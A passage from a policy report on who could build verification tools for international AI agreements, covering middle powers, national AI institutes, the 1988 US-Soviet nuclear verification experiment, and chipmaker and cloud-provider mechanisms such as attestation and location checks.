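Founders will find the right to reopen decisions the hardest to accept, because they will have spent years on the work and a newcomer could use the right to cause delay. A time limit on each review would contain that risk. Without the right, a newcomer is in much the same position as the observers who left the disarmament partnership.

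None of this would make a sealed chip neutral, so a bloc should start with software, record formats and taps that others can take apart.

### The case for middle powers

The founding members need not include the United States or China. Middle powers, meaning countries with money and technical skill that are not leading in AI, could build the first tools and offer them to both. Sweden and Norway played a similar role in the nuclear test ban by supplying the chair and the scientific secretary of the Group of Scientific Experts. A country with no leading AI company to protect also has less reason to bias a test in its own favour.

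Many such countries avoid choosing sides. Science and Technology Daily cites a September report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which found that many middle powers are joining initiatives on all sides. Kazakhstan, for example, signed Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July. Brazil belongs to WAICO and has worked with Norway, a NATO member, on the proposal for a UN group on disarmament verification.

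Their main handicap is dependence on larger powers. The United States and China together hold about 90% of the computing power in the UN panel's figures. According to Tanner and colleagues, many Pax Silica signatories also want reassurance that they will keep access to the best American models, after the US government held up the release of one from Anthropic. If Washington objected to a Chinese engineer in one of their laboratories, governments with that worry might give way.

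Middle powers can start this work despite their shortage of computers. Norway, Brazil, Singapore and Kazakhstan could pay for a blind trial with invented requests, which needs only ordinary computers, and invite laboratories in Washington and Beijing to take part as equals. They would need the United States or China only later, to test a tap on a large cluster.

Neither Washington nor Beijing would trust all four states. Beijing would worry about Norway's ties to American intelligence, and Washington about Kazakhstan's closeness to Russia and China. The group could use that suspicion by requiring two signatures on each result the laboratory releases, one from an official acceptable to Washington and one from an official acceptable to Beijing, much as Cankaya's sealed cluster uses two computers. Either official could then block an embarrassing finding, so the group would have to publish every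 refusal and the name of the official who made it.

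## National AI institutes and government laboratories

Middle powers would have to find engineers for such a laboratory, and several governments already employ people with the right skills. Since 2023, these governments have set up national AI institutes that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Some governments also run laboratories with decades of experience in checking compliance with nuclear treaties. These institutes and laboratories could start work on AI verification with their existing staff and security clearances, but each answers to a single government.

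### What the institutes can do today

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It belongs to the science ministry, DSIT, which budgeted £66 million for it in 2025–26 and plans to spend £60 million a year until 2029–30. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

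The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before companies release them, informs British and allied policymakers, and has more than £15 million for research grants. It has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) warn in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that its access to models depends on the goodwill of AI companies and has come under threat. That goodwill has given AISI access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. Milton points out that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing.

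AISI needs no permission to test models that anyone can download. It tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that their hacking skills matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests unreleased models under a voluntary framework. It began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, thinks the US government still lacks the institutions to keep up with technical developments in AI. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and has recommended a staff of 184.

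In 2024, Singapore made an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University its national AI institute. China's nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is an alliance of universities, laboratories and think tanks, including Tsinghua University, that was launched in February 2025. Staff and budget figures that could be compared with Britain's are hard to find for either. An alliance is harder to work with than a single institute, because a foreign partner has to find out which member has the engineers.

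All this experience is with testing models that developers have offered for testing, which is only part of verification. A verifier also has to consider that a developer may be running another model it has not disclosed.

### A network without China

The institutes work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. The British and American institutes had dropped the word "safety" from their own names less than a year earlier.

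The network's ten members, according to IFP, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. The members could agree on a common format for test results, but a format developed without Chinese engineers would start with the same disadvantage as one from Pax Silica.

IFP's 23rd recommendation offers a way around this. The members would work with institutes in other countries, including China, to harmonise their risk guidelines and verification techniques, and then take the results to larger groups of states. China would not have to join, so the members would not have to agree on admitting it. IFP also gives a practical reason to involve countries besides the United States and China, since American and Chinese developers both use large amounts of computing power in third countries.

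### Plans for Britain and the United States

Milton, who runs the verification firm Amodo, wants AISI to set up a verification team. The team would start as an outside reviewer of existing pilots, including Amodo's own in Sheffield, and try to disguise a training run as inference to test whether the equipment detects it. Later it would give grants to companies, nonprofits and universities, and host experiments with other governments. Milton thinks even £10 million, a sixth of what DSIT plans to spend on AISI in a year, would put Britain in the lead.

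The money would buy little hardware. IFP estimates that one rack-scale AI system costs more than $3 million and an ideal cluster for prototypes perhaps tens of millions, so a British team would have to borrow machines. Milton suggests the national supercomputer Isambard and the AI Growth Zones, areas the government has set aside for data centres, and also offers Amodo's own cluster. But a team that depended on Amodo's cluster could hardly review Amodo's pilot independently.

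Two other parts of the plan could weaken a British team's standing abroad. Milton proposes that AISI ask OpenAI and Anthropic which verification projects they want completed, and build a research agenda from the answers. The answers would be useful, but this approach would give two American companies an early say in what the tools check. Milton also promotes the work as a source of "international leverage" for Britain, which may persuade a minister but could make Chinese officials suspicious of Britain's motives.

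IFP's plan for the United States is much larger. CAISI and industry would lead a consortium to fund prototypes, build test clusters and construct a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could verify. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would run a separate programme. IFP compares this with Project Vela, the American effort to detect Soviet nuclear tests after the partial test ban of 1963. But the Vela satellites operated from space and, unlike a network tap, needed no consent from the other side.

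The consortium would also stage a contest. National institutes or companies would each receive a small cluster, make mock agreements with one another about how they would use their clusters, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that someone else had cheated. IFP admits that no contest can reproduce an attack by a leading intelligence service.

IFP's 22nd recommendation is to use the current US-China dialogue to draft guidelines for managing rapid advances in AI. The two sides would also discuss which verification tools each would use, and whether to audit each other or bring in a third party. The aim at this stage is to inform each country's own development of the tools, so neither would have to open a data centre.

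The same report contains proposals that would make Beijing suspicious of the first two. IFP wants tighter controls on chip exports, a role for CAISI in advising on those controls, and more American spying on the executives and computer systems of Chinese AI laboratories. Chinese state television had called for the talks to keep security separate from commercial competition, but under IFP's plan CAISI would work on both.

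IFP recognises that American involvement may reduce foreign confidence in the tools. It would prefer that other governments take part in the research, or at least see it, but judges that speed matters more. Putting speed first is sound for an early prototype that engineers expect to throw away, but much less so for anything a rival would have to install, because the time saved is lost if the rival insists on a redesign.

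An older proposal would give the work to a nuclear laboratory. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers a future in which the US government has taken over the development of human-level AI. The government would need the option of stopping development, and an agreement to stop would need verification. A project at a Department of Energy laboratory, possibly Sandia in New Mexico, would develop on-chip verification mechanisms and study how to apply inspections and remote sensing to AI. The project would be separate from the secret AI project and have less stringent clearances, so that foreign specialists could contribute. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the takeover is likely or desirable, and the verification project would make sense without a takeover.

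### Has any government paid for this?

No government appears to have announced a dedicated programme to build equipment for verifying AI agreements. In August 2026 Milton expected a joint paper with AISI to be the first public work on such schemes with any government collaborator. Governments have made smaller contributions. AISI took part in a privacy demonstration with the nonprofit OpenMined, and government money pays for the red team at Lucid Computing's trial site.

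Britain looks most likely to go further. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out principles for a G20 agreement on AI in 2027, and The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) lists "independent verification of development" among them. The government's own summary, Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), describes a more modest aim, that independent experts be able to check whether developers are managing the risks. In it, the government also offers AISI's expertise to other countries and promises that AISI will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

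The United States and China both belong to the G20, so these standards could reach Chinese officials in a way that the institutes' network cannot. But the standards may cover only what companies disclose about their models. The Treasury's description of the extra £120 million does not mention checks between states.

### Two explosions in 1988

The best precedent for the joint experiments that Milton proposes took place late in the Cold War. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A companion treaty in 1976 applied the same limit to nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation. By the mid-1980s neither treaty had entered into force, largely because the two governments could not agree on how to measure an explosion's yield.

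Soviet officials favoured seismology, in which a distant station records the shock from a test and analysts estimate the yield from its strength. Rock under the Nevada test site absorbs more of the energy than rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a bomb of the same yield produces a weaker signal in Nevada. An analyst who used the Nevada formula would therefore overestimate the yield of Soviet tests, and some American accusations that Moscow was breaking the limit rested on such estimates.

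The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and instruments record how quickly the cable shortens. A bigger explosion crushes it faster. The method doesn't need the seismic formula, but the measuring team has to work beside another country's nuclear device.

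In May 1988, at a summit in Moscow, the American and Soviet governments agreed to a Joint Verification Experiment, which would try both methods at both countries' test sites. On 17 August a Soviet team measured an American explosion, Kearsarge, in Nevada. On 14 September an American team measured a Soviet one, Shagan, at the Semipalatinsk site in Kazakhstan. The hosts took their own measurements, seismic stations in both countries recorded the shocks, and each side gave the other the yields of five earlier tests to help with calibration.

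Both visiting teams obtained usable readings. In 1989, the seismologists Lynn Sykes and Göran Ekström compared the methods' results for the Kazakh explosion and found that the results agreed closely. This weakened the American argument that only a cable could give a reliable measurement. The experiment also showed that each government could put up with the other's engineers at one of its most secret sites.

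On 1 June 1990 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed new verification protocols for the two treaties. For tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the protocol to the threshold treaty allowed both cable measurements and monitoring from seismic stations inside the testing country. Both treaties took effect that December.

The experiment deserves only part of the credit, because Gorbachev had already accepted American inspectors under the missile treaty of December 1987 and negotiators had a limit of 150 kilotons to work with. AI has no comparable limit. The experiment turned an argument about cheating into one about measurement, which engineers could help settle. Scientists from each side's weapons laboratories did much of the work, and neither government needed to think the other's laboratory was neutral.

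### What an AI version would measure

An AI experiment needs a computing job whose nature is known to the host but hidden from the visitors. Each country could set aside a cluster of less than one megawatt, the size IFP suggests for its contest, and run openly available models on invented data. Some sessions would be inference and some would be training. In others, the host would train a model and do its best to disguise the work as inference.

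The visitors would bring two kinds of instrument, power meters and network taps. A power meter is the counterpart of the seismic station because it can sit outside the cluster and reveals little about the work. Training usually draws more power than inference and has large coordinated peaks, while inference draws power more evenly. According to IFP, whether a determined host could hide the difference is an open question. A network tap is the counterpart of the cable because it should give better evidence but has to sit much closer to the host's secrets. The host would use the same instruments, and after each batch the teams would compare their answers with the correct ones.

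AI engineers can repeat a test many times, which is a large advantage over the teams of 1988, who had a single explosion at each site. If the visitors catch the disguised training in all of 20 sessions, they could still be missing up to 14% of such runs, at the usual 95% confidence level. About 300 sessions without a miss would lower that figure to 1%, and at an hour each, run back to back, they would take less than two weeks.

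The experiment should also measure what the visitors learn by accident. The host could plant a harmless secret, such as an invented model design, and challenge the visitors to work it out from their readings. Britain did something similar between 1988 and 1990, when it ran mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to find out whether it could prove compliance without giving secrets away.

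This trial would put a rival's equipment inside a real building, whereas in the blind trial laboratories examine the same records on their own premises. Even a finished device could fail here, because customs officers would have to admit it and security staff would have to decide which screws a visitor may undo.

### Which laboratories could run it

| Body | What it would bring | What a rival might object to |
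|---|---|---|
| AISI | Experienced model testers and help from British cyber specialists | Britain is an American ally, and AISI needs the goodwill of American companies |
| CAISI | Contacts with the leading AI companies and with government chip experts | Its possible role in export controls |
| Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center | Three decades of work with scientists from rival countries | It belongs to a nuclear weapons laboratory |
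| Singapore's institute | A meeting place that both sides can easily reach | Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration |
| A Chinese university or state laboratory | Chinese clusters, chips and engineers | Few known specialists in treaty verification |

Sandia's centre has the most relevant history. It has worked on monitoring and confidence-building since 1994, and in the 1990s it brought American and Russian scientists together on arms control. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, count at least eight unofficial or semi-official US-China dialogues on AI since 2022, and find that most participants came from foreign policy or the military. They want more engineers to take part, and suggest that the centre could choose topics and run meetings as a "neutral third party".

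Camp and Bachman wrote this for Sandia, so they are recommending their own institution. A Honeywell subsidiary runs the laboratory for the US nuclear weapons agency, and few people in Beijing would consider it neutral. Sandia could still represent the American side in a joint experiment, as weapons scientists did in 1988, but Singapore or another third country would be a better chair.

### State attackers, and the trouble with them

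Government bodies have an advantage in competence that no university or small firm can match, because they can ask their own intelligence services to attack the equipment. Milton proposes that AISI work with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and IFP wants American intelligence agencies to attack the pilot data centre. A tap that survives such an attack has passed a much harder test than commercial certification.

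An agency that attacks a device bound for Chinese data centres and finds a weakness has a reason to keep it secret. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, so its testers would work for the organisation best able to exploit any flaw they found. Requiring testers to report every flaw to all parties would help only if outsiders could detect violations, and they usually could not. It would be safer to let each side's agencies attack the final design separately, because each side would then have to assume that the other had found the same flaws.

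AISI's leadership has developed close ties to both intelligence and politics. The encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute* lists Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, as interim director in early 2026. Others have since taken over, but in September the new vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). These ties give AISI influence at home, but they also give foreign governments reason to doubt that AISI's engineers could refuse a request from the British state.

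Companies also have some influence over the institutes, because an institute that cannot compel access has reason to avoid upsetting the companies that grant it. The British budget includes up to £200 million in AI credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new biosecurity laboratory. AISI does not receive these credits, but the government that owns it now has more to lose in a dispute with either company.

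The British and American institutes have clear legitimacy at home, because elected governments fund them and can dismiss their leaders. That control also means that a new government can change their work. President Biden's 2023 order required companies that trained large models to share safety results with the government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In Britain, AISI has gained money and attention since Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, but a builder with a ten-year project could not count on every change of leadership going so well. Publishing designs as they are finished would at least let someone else continue the work if a government dropped it.

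### Can two biased institutes correct each other?

A common reply is that one national institute's bias does not matter if the rival country has its own institute. The American and Chinese institutes would each look for faults in the other country's declarations and expose any tricks. The parties to most bilateral treaties inspect each other this way, and the advantage is that it does not require anyone to be impartial.

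Testing by rival national laboratories works well while a tool is still being developed. If each side attacks the other's design, national loyalty gives it a motive to find faults, and the other side can confirm a successful attack by repeating it. Rival testing also worked in 1988, when American and Soviet teams measured the same nuclear explosion and could compare their results.

Checks by a second institute help less with mistakes that the two institutes share. Suppose each misses one false declaration in ten. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. If the errors come from a fault in open-source software that both use, both will miss the same one in ten, and the second institute adds nothing. Separately written software reduces that risk, but it doesn't address a shared interest, such as the wish of both militaries to keep their own models out of the checks.

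The American and Chinese institutes may also disagree when real accusations are at stake. If a declaration fails the Chinese test but passes the American one, each government will believe its own institute. Requiring both institutes to agree before reporting a violation would let either one protect its own side, but accepting a finding from only one would let either start a crisis.

A third institute could re-run the disputed record if the prover still had the data and let the institute into the sealed cluster. Singapore, Japan and Kenya all belong to the institutes' network, though Japan is an American ally and all three would need training. But first, China would have to choose a laboratory as its half of the pair.

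## Chipmakers and cloud providers

A national institute can attack a monitoring device or re-run a disputed record, but private companies control the keys inside AI chips and the data centres where most of those chips run. Nvidia designs most of the advanced AI chips sold outside China and controls the cryptographic keys used to prove a chip is genuine. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing from their own data centres and know which customer used which machines. Other builders of verification infrastructure can work around some of these companies' control, but not all of it.

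### What on-chip mechanisms can prove

The simplest on-chip mechanism is a signed report, which engineers call attestation. When software requests a report, the chip measures its own firmware (the low-level code that runs it) and settings, then signs the measurements with its own private key. A checking service compares them with the values the manufacturer expects. Nvidia's free monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, can run this check daily or on demand on the two newest generations of Nvidia's chips, but not on the generation that includes the H100. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, but not which model the chip ran or whether the work was training.

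To check where a chip is, a server at a known location sends it a random number and times how long the chip takes to sign the number and send it back. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip can be no more than 100 kilometres away. A cheater can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer than it is, because the signal can't travel faster than light.

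*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s. Its location estimates are rough because real networks are slower and less direct than a straight fibre. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell France from China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian side of the strait, or one building from the next.

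Confidential computing, which is already on sale, keeps data encrypted outside a protected part of the hardware, so that even the owner of the building cannot read it. Before sending any data, a customer usually asks for a signed report confirming that the machine runs the agreed code. OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic used technology of this general kind in their demonstration. The participants inspected the code together and then ran it on private data from several organisations without showing the data to one another. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for checking commercial models, but not for protecting state secrets, because its designers did not expect an attack by a great power.

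Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) exist only as a design. A security processor would sit beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that would disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. The processor would monitor the data going in and out and block forbidden work, such as a training run above an agreed size. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, explain that a quorum of authorised parties could change the rules through regular firmware updates.

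Changeable rules would partly answer the objection that early builders have to guess a treaty's terms. But a processor that can block a training run can also be shut off remotely, so a country outvoted in the quorum could lose the use of its own chips. Giving each major power a veto over new rules would prevent that, though any one of them could then hold up an urgent change.

| Mechanism | Status in December 2026 | What it can show | What it leaves open |
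|---|---|---|---|
| Signed report | On sale | The chip is genuine and its firmware unaltered | What the chip computed |
| Location check | Demonstrated; Nvidia offers its own location software | The chip's rough position | What the chip computed, and where unresponsive chips are |
| Confidential computing | On sale | Agreed code ran on data that stayed private | Whether a state could break the protection |
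| FlexHEG | Design only | The chip can do only permitted work | Whether rivals would trust the processor and enclosure |

Chinese companies have some of the same technology. Hygon sells server processors with its own form of confidential computing. It is less clear whether Huawei's Ascend AI chips can produce a signed report or support a location check that a foreign inspector could use. Even if they can, Huawei would control the keys, so American inspectors would have the same doubts about it that Chinese inspectors have about Nvidia.

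### What the cloud providers know

A cloud provider knows who rented its chips, how many and for how long, even when confidential computing hides the work itself. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. A thousand of them, running for 30 days at 40% of that speed, would do about 10^24 operations, the ceiling in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement. Renting a thousand H100s for a month would therefore be a reason to look more closely, although the customer may only have been using a finished model to answer requests.

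These records have gaps. A customer could divide a large job among several providers, and no single bill would look unusual. Comparing bills across competing companies could catch this, but may raise antitrust problems. Armed forces and some AI companies also run their own data centres, where no outside provider keeps records.

American regulations have begun to require part of this record-keeping. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that do significant work for Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows the site will provide these customers with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 760 H100s, which could reach the draft agreement's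 ceiling in under six weeks.

The rule counts data centres that operate as one system together, and it identifies each customer by its ultimate parent company. To comply, a data centre operator must therefore know who ultimately owns each customer and how much computing each one uses. A treaty verifier would need the same information, but for American customers as well.

### Location checks become American policy

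On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence software, but it gave no start date. The software will let them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export-control agency. It covers more than 100,000 chips so far, a small share of the millions that Nvidia has sold.

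Nvidia first described the software a year earlier as an optional tool for spotting faults and saving power. The company stressed that customers would install it themselves, that it could not change a chip's settings, and that the chips contained no tracking hardware. All of that may still be true, but some foreign customers will no longer be able to decline the software. A government deciding whether to allow an American monitoring tool would have to consider what the tool might be used for a year later.

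Congress may soon go further with the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting American AI chips to China. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" (software, hardware or periodic on-site audits) for exported AI chips. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, makes the sound objection that a smuggler can move the evidence before the auditors arrive unless audits are random or come at very short notice.

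On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the last approval the act needed, but Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

Earlier plans were more intrusive. Before the act was introduced, Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster originally wanted rules to keep unlicensed chips from starting up. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* found that a draft of the act avoided mandatory kill switches and postponed more invasive controls until after a feasibility study.

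The industry resisted even the milder version. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing, so the claim rests on Foster's word. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet already does something similar with its own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

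Nvidia's November announcement largely settles the matter for approximate location. The episode also shows a risk for anyone who commissions verification tools. Chipmakers know far more than outsiders about what their chips can do, and their trade association may call a feature impractical when its members do not want it.

### The H20 case

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American limits on the chips it could sell to China. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company over suspected backdoors in the chip. The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in exported chips. The Chip Security Act had been introduced in Congress less than three months earlier. The statement also cited American AI experts as saying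 that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The regulator was reacting to these American proposals and claims, and it did not identify a specific backdoor.

The regulator asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that the company's chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely (Fortune, 2025). A few days later, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* added that the company's chips should not have such features, and argued against American proposals to require them. The denial may well be accurate, but Beijing could not confirm it without examining the chip much more closely than a customer normally can.

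Nvidia's sales of the H20 fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter to October. The summons was only one cause, since Washington had required a licence for sales since April and Beijing already wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. After the summons, the press reported that Chinese officials were discouraging purchases of the H20 and, in November, that new guidance told state-funded data centres under development to use only domestic AI chips.

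Beijing did not apply this policy consistently. In January 2026, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner, it let three of China's largest technology companies buy the more powerful H200 while still promoting domestic development. By December, Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China under licence and was telling investors to expect no revenue there. Faisal notes, however, that less advanced chips had still earned Nvidia $2.4 billion in China in the previous quarter.

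The H200 purchases suggest that Beijing will tolerate hardware it distrusts when Chinese companies badly need the computing power. But a verification feature adds no computing power. As Chinese data centres switch to Chinese chips, features built into Nvidia chips will also cover less of China's computing, whether or not Beijing trusts them.

### What separate devices still need from the firms

Designers who want to avoid another H20 dispute can put the monitoring outside the chip, in network taps that each country builds for itself. The taps would not depend on the honesty of the monitored chips or on a chipmaker's secret keys, but their builders would still need help from the firms:

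- Chipmakers would have to explain how their chips round numbers, so that a verifier can reproduce the declared work exactly.
- Production records and serial numbers from the factory would be the starting point for a chip register.
- Cloud providers would have to show inspectors every cable that leaves a cluster and let them fit and guard the taps.
- Job logs and maintenance records would help a verifier distinguish a broken part from a false declaration.

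The verifier could check some of the information that companies provide. Inspectors can compare a wiring plan with the building, and if a chipmaker incorrectly describes how its chips round numbers, honest customers will fail their checks and complain. It is harder to get companies to share trade secrets, especially how chips inside a cluster exchange data. A network tap at the cluster's outer boundary requires less of this information because traffic there mostly follows public networking standards.

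### Good engineers with a stake in the answer

Chipmakers and cloud providers are by far the most competent candidates at making chips and running large clusters. Nvidia can put a function into millions of chips, and a large cloud provider sees more hardware faults in a week than a university laboratory would see in years. But their commercial experience prepares them less well for attacks by a state. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that chip companies hurry products to market and compromise on security testing, while buyers are poorly equipped to judge how secure the products are.

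These firms have little legitimacy as builders of verification infrastructure. Shareholders choose their directors, and a foreign government that objects to a design cannot vote or appeal. Whether governments accept the firms' work depends on what they supply. Beijing might accept a published description of how an Nvidia chip rounds numbers, since its own engineers could test it, but the H20 case gives it strong reason to reject a sealed monitoring function.

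Capture is an unusual problem here because the firms belong to the industry the tools would monitor. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the company's reorganisation in October 2025, a stake then worth about $135 billion. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by then. Google has also invested in Anthropic, sells it computing power and competes with it through Gemini. If Microsoft's records showed that OpenAI had broken a limit, Microsoft could lose money both as an investor and as a supplier. Its staff could interpret ambiguous logs in OpenAI's favour without forging anything. Chinese providers have similar conflicts. Alibaba, for instance, develops the Qwen models and runs one of China's largest cloud businesses.

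Verification could hurt or help a chipmaker's sales. A chipmaker may lose a market if customers there distrust a verification feature, as Nvidia feared in China, but a feature that regulators require may open other markets. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a sales executive whose company has customers in Malaysia. The executive worried that new American rules would slow his business, but he would readily promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped his customers get chips.

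Nvidia's position has changed with its circumstances. In 2025 it lobbied to remove an earlier export measure from the defence bill. At a hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Jim Banks complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting his bill and now said it supported the bill. Nvidia has little revenue left to protect in China, so it has less to lose by accepting American location rules, but also less reason to design anything that Chinese engineers would approve. Governments that rely on a chipmaker's goodwill should expect it to change with the market.

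### Can one feature serve export controls and a treaty?

There is a good case for using the same location check for export controls and treaty verification. A smuggled cluster could train a forbidden model, so a treaty verifier and an export-control officer would both want to find it. If the Chip Security Act becomes law, chipmakers may have a working system years before a treaty could produce one, and American companies would bear much of the cost.

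However, the two systems would cover different chips. American export controls are meant to keep computing power away from China. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted a tag on every chip that leaves the United States "so we can tell what country it goes to". Chips that stay in the United States don't need such a tag, but they are the ones Beijing would most want to count under an agreement.

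Some of the same officials would also be involved. BIS (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the November rule on remote access, and Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the talks with China. Nvidia's new vice president for global intelligence will lead a team that works with the intelligence community. Nvidia's steps are ordinary for a company under pressure to prevent smuggling, but they would make it very hard to persuade Beijing that the company's location data would be used only for a treaty.

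Nobody can prove that an agency has forgotten a chip's location once it has seen it. A safer design would therefore never give export-control officers the location, instead of relying on governments' promises to keep treaty data from them. Each chip would report to a body run by both sides, which would release only whether the chip was at a declared site. The system would need to cover American data centres from the start and use different keys from those used for export audits. It would still miss chips that do not reply. A missing reply would be a reason to investigate but not proof of cheating.

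### Open designs, outside audits and paying customers

Openness is the usual remedy for distrust of a chipmaker. Aarne and Petrie suggest building on open-source security projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra together, so competitors can evidently share a security component. But a published design can still contain a deliberately hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards whose specifications were public. They propose that experts from rival countries justify every design choice to one another.

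If the rivals could not work together, each bloc could supply its own security processor, built to the same specification. Both processors would examine everything, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie say this duplication might, for example, raise security costs from 5% to 10%, and think the idea could still be viable. The enclosure is a harder problem because engineers cannot verify a physical barrier as thoroughly as code. Each bloc might therefore build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would have a strong incentive to make them secure.

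Chip factories would also need monitoring. Aarne and Petrie propose picking about one device in every thousand at random and testing it exhaustively. If an attacker had slipped 1,000 bad devices into production, the testers would have a 63% chance of picking at least one. With 100 bad devices, the chance would fall to about 10%. Random testing is therefore much better at deterring a large secret training run, which needs many compromised chips, than at stopping the theft of a model, which might need only one.

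Outside audits could begin with products already on sale. Customers can read the source code of the Nvidia Fleet Intelligence program that runs on their machines, but Nvidia's service determines whether a chip passes. If Nvidia published the values it expects from a healthy chip, an independent auditor could run a second service and compare the results. The auditor could catch a false pass, but would still have to trust the keys and circuits inside the chip.

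Customer demand may do more than audits to get verification equipment installed. Harack expects companies and governments to want proof of which model they are using and proof that the provider has not kept their data. The same tools could show compliance with company standards, national law and international agreements, which would make each cheaper to verify. Cloud providers would then have a reason to install the equipment before any treaty exists, and engineers would learn how often it fails in ordinary use.

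Most of those customers, though, would want protection against a provider that quietly substitutes a cheaper model, and would have little reason to pay for protection against a foreign intelligence service. Governments or philanthropists would have to fund that, and they would want the work done by engineers who neither sell chips nor have a stake in an AI company.

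## Universities, nonprofits and small engineering firms

Engineers who neither sell chips nor own part of an AI company mostly work at universities, nonprofits and small firms. They have no government mandate and no right to enter data centres, but they can start as soon as they are funded. In 1986 a private American group put monitoring equipment near the main Soviet nuclear test site, two years before an official American team measured an explosion there.

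### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. President Ronald Reagan refused, and his officials argued, among other things, that nobody could adequately verify a test ban. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental nonprofit, set out to challenge that argument, and on 28 May 1986 it signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations near each country's main test site.

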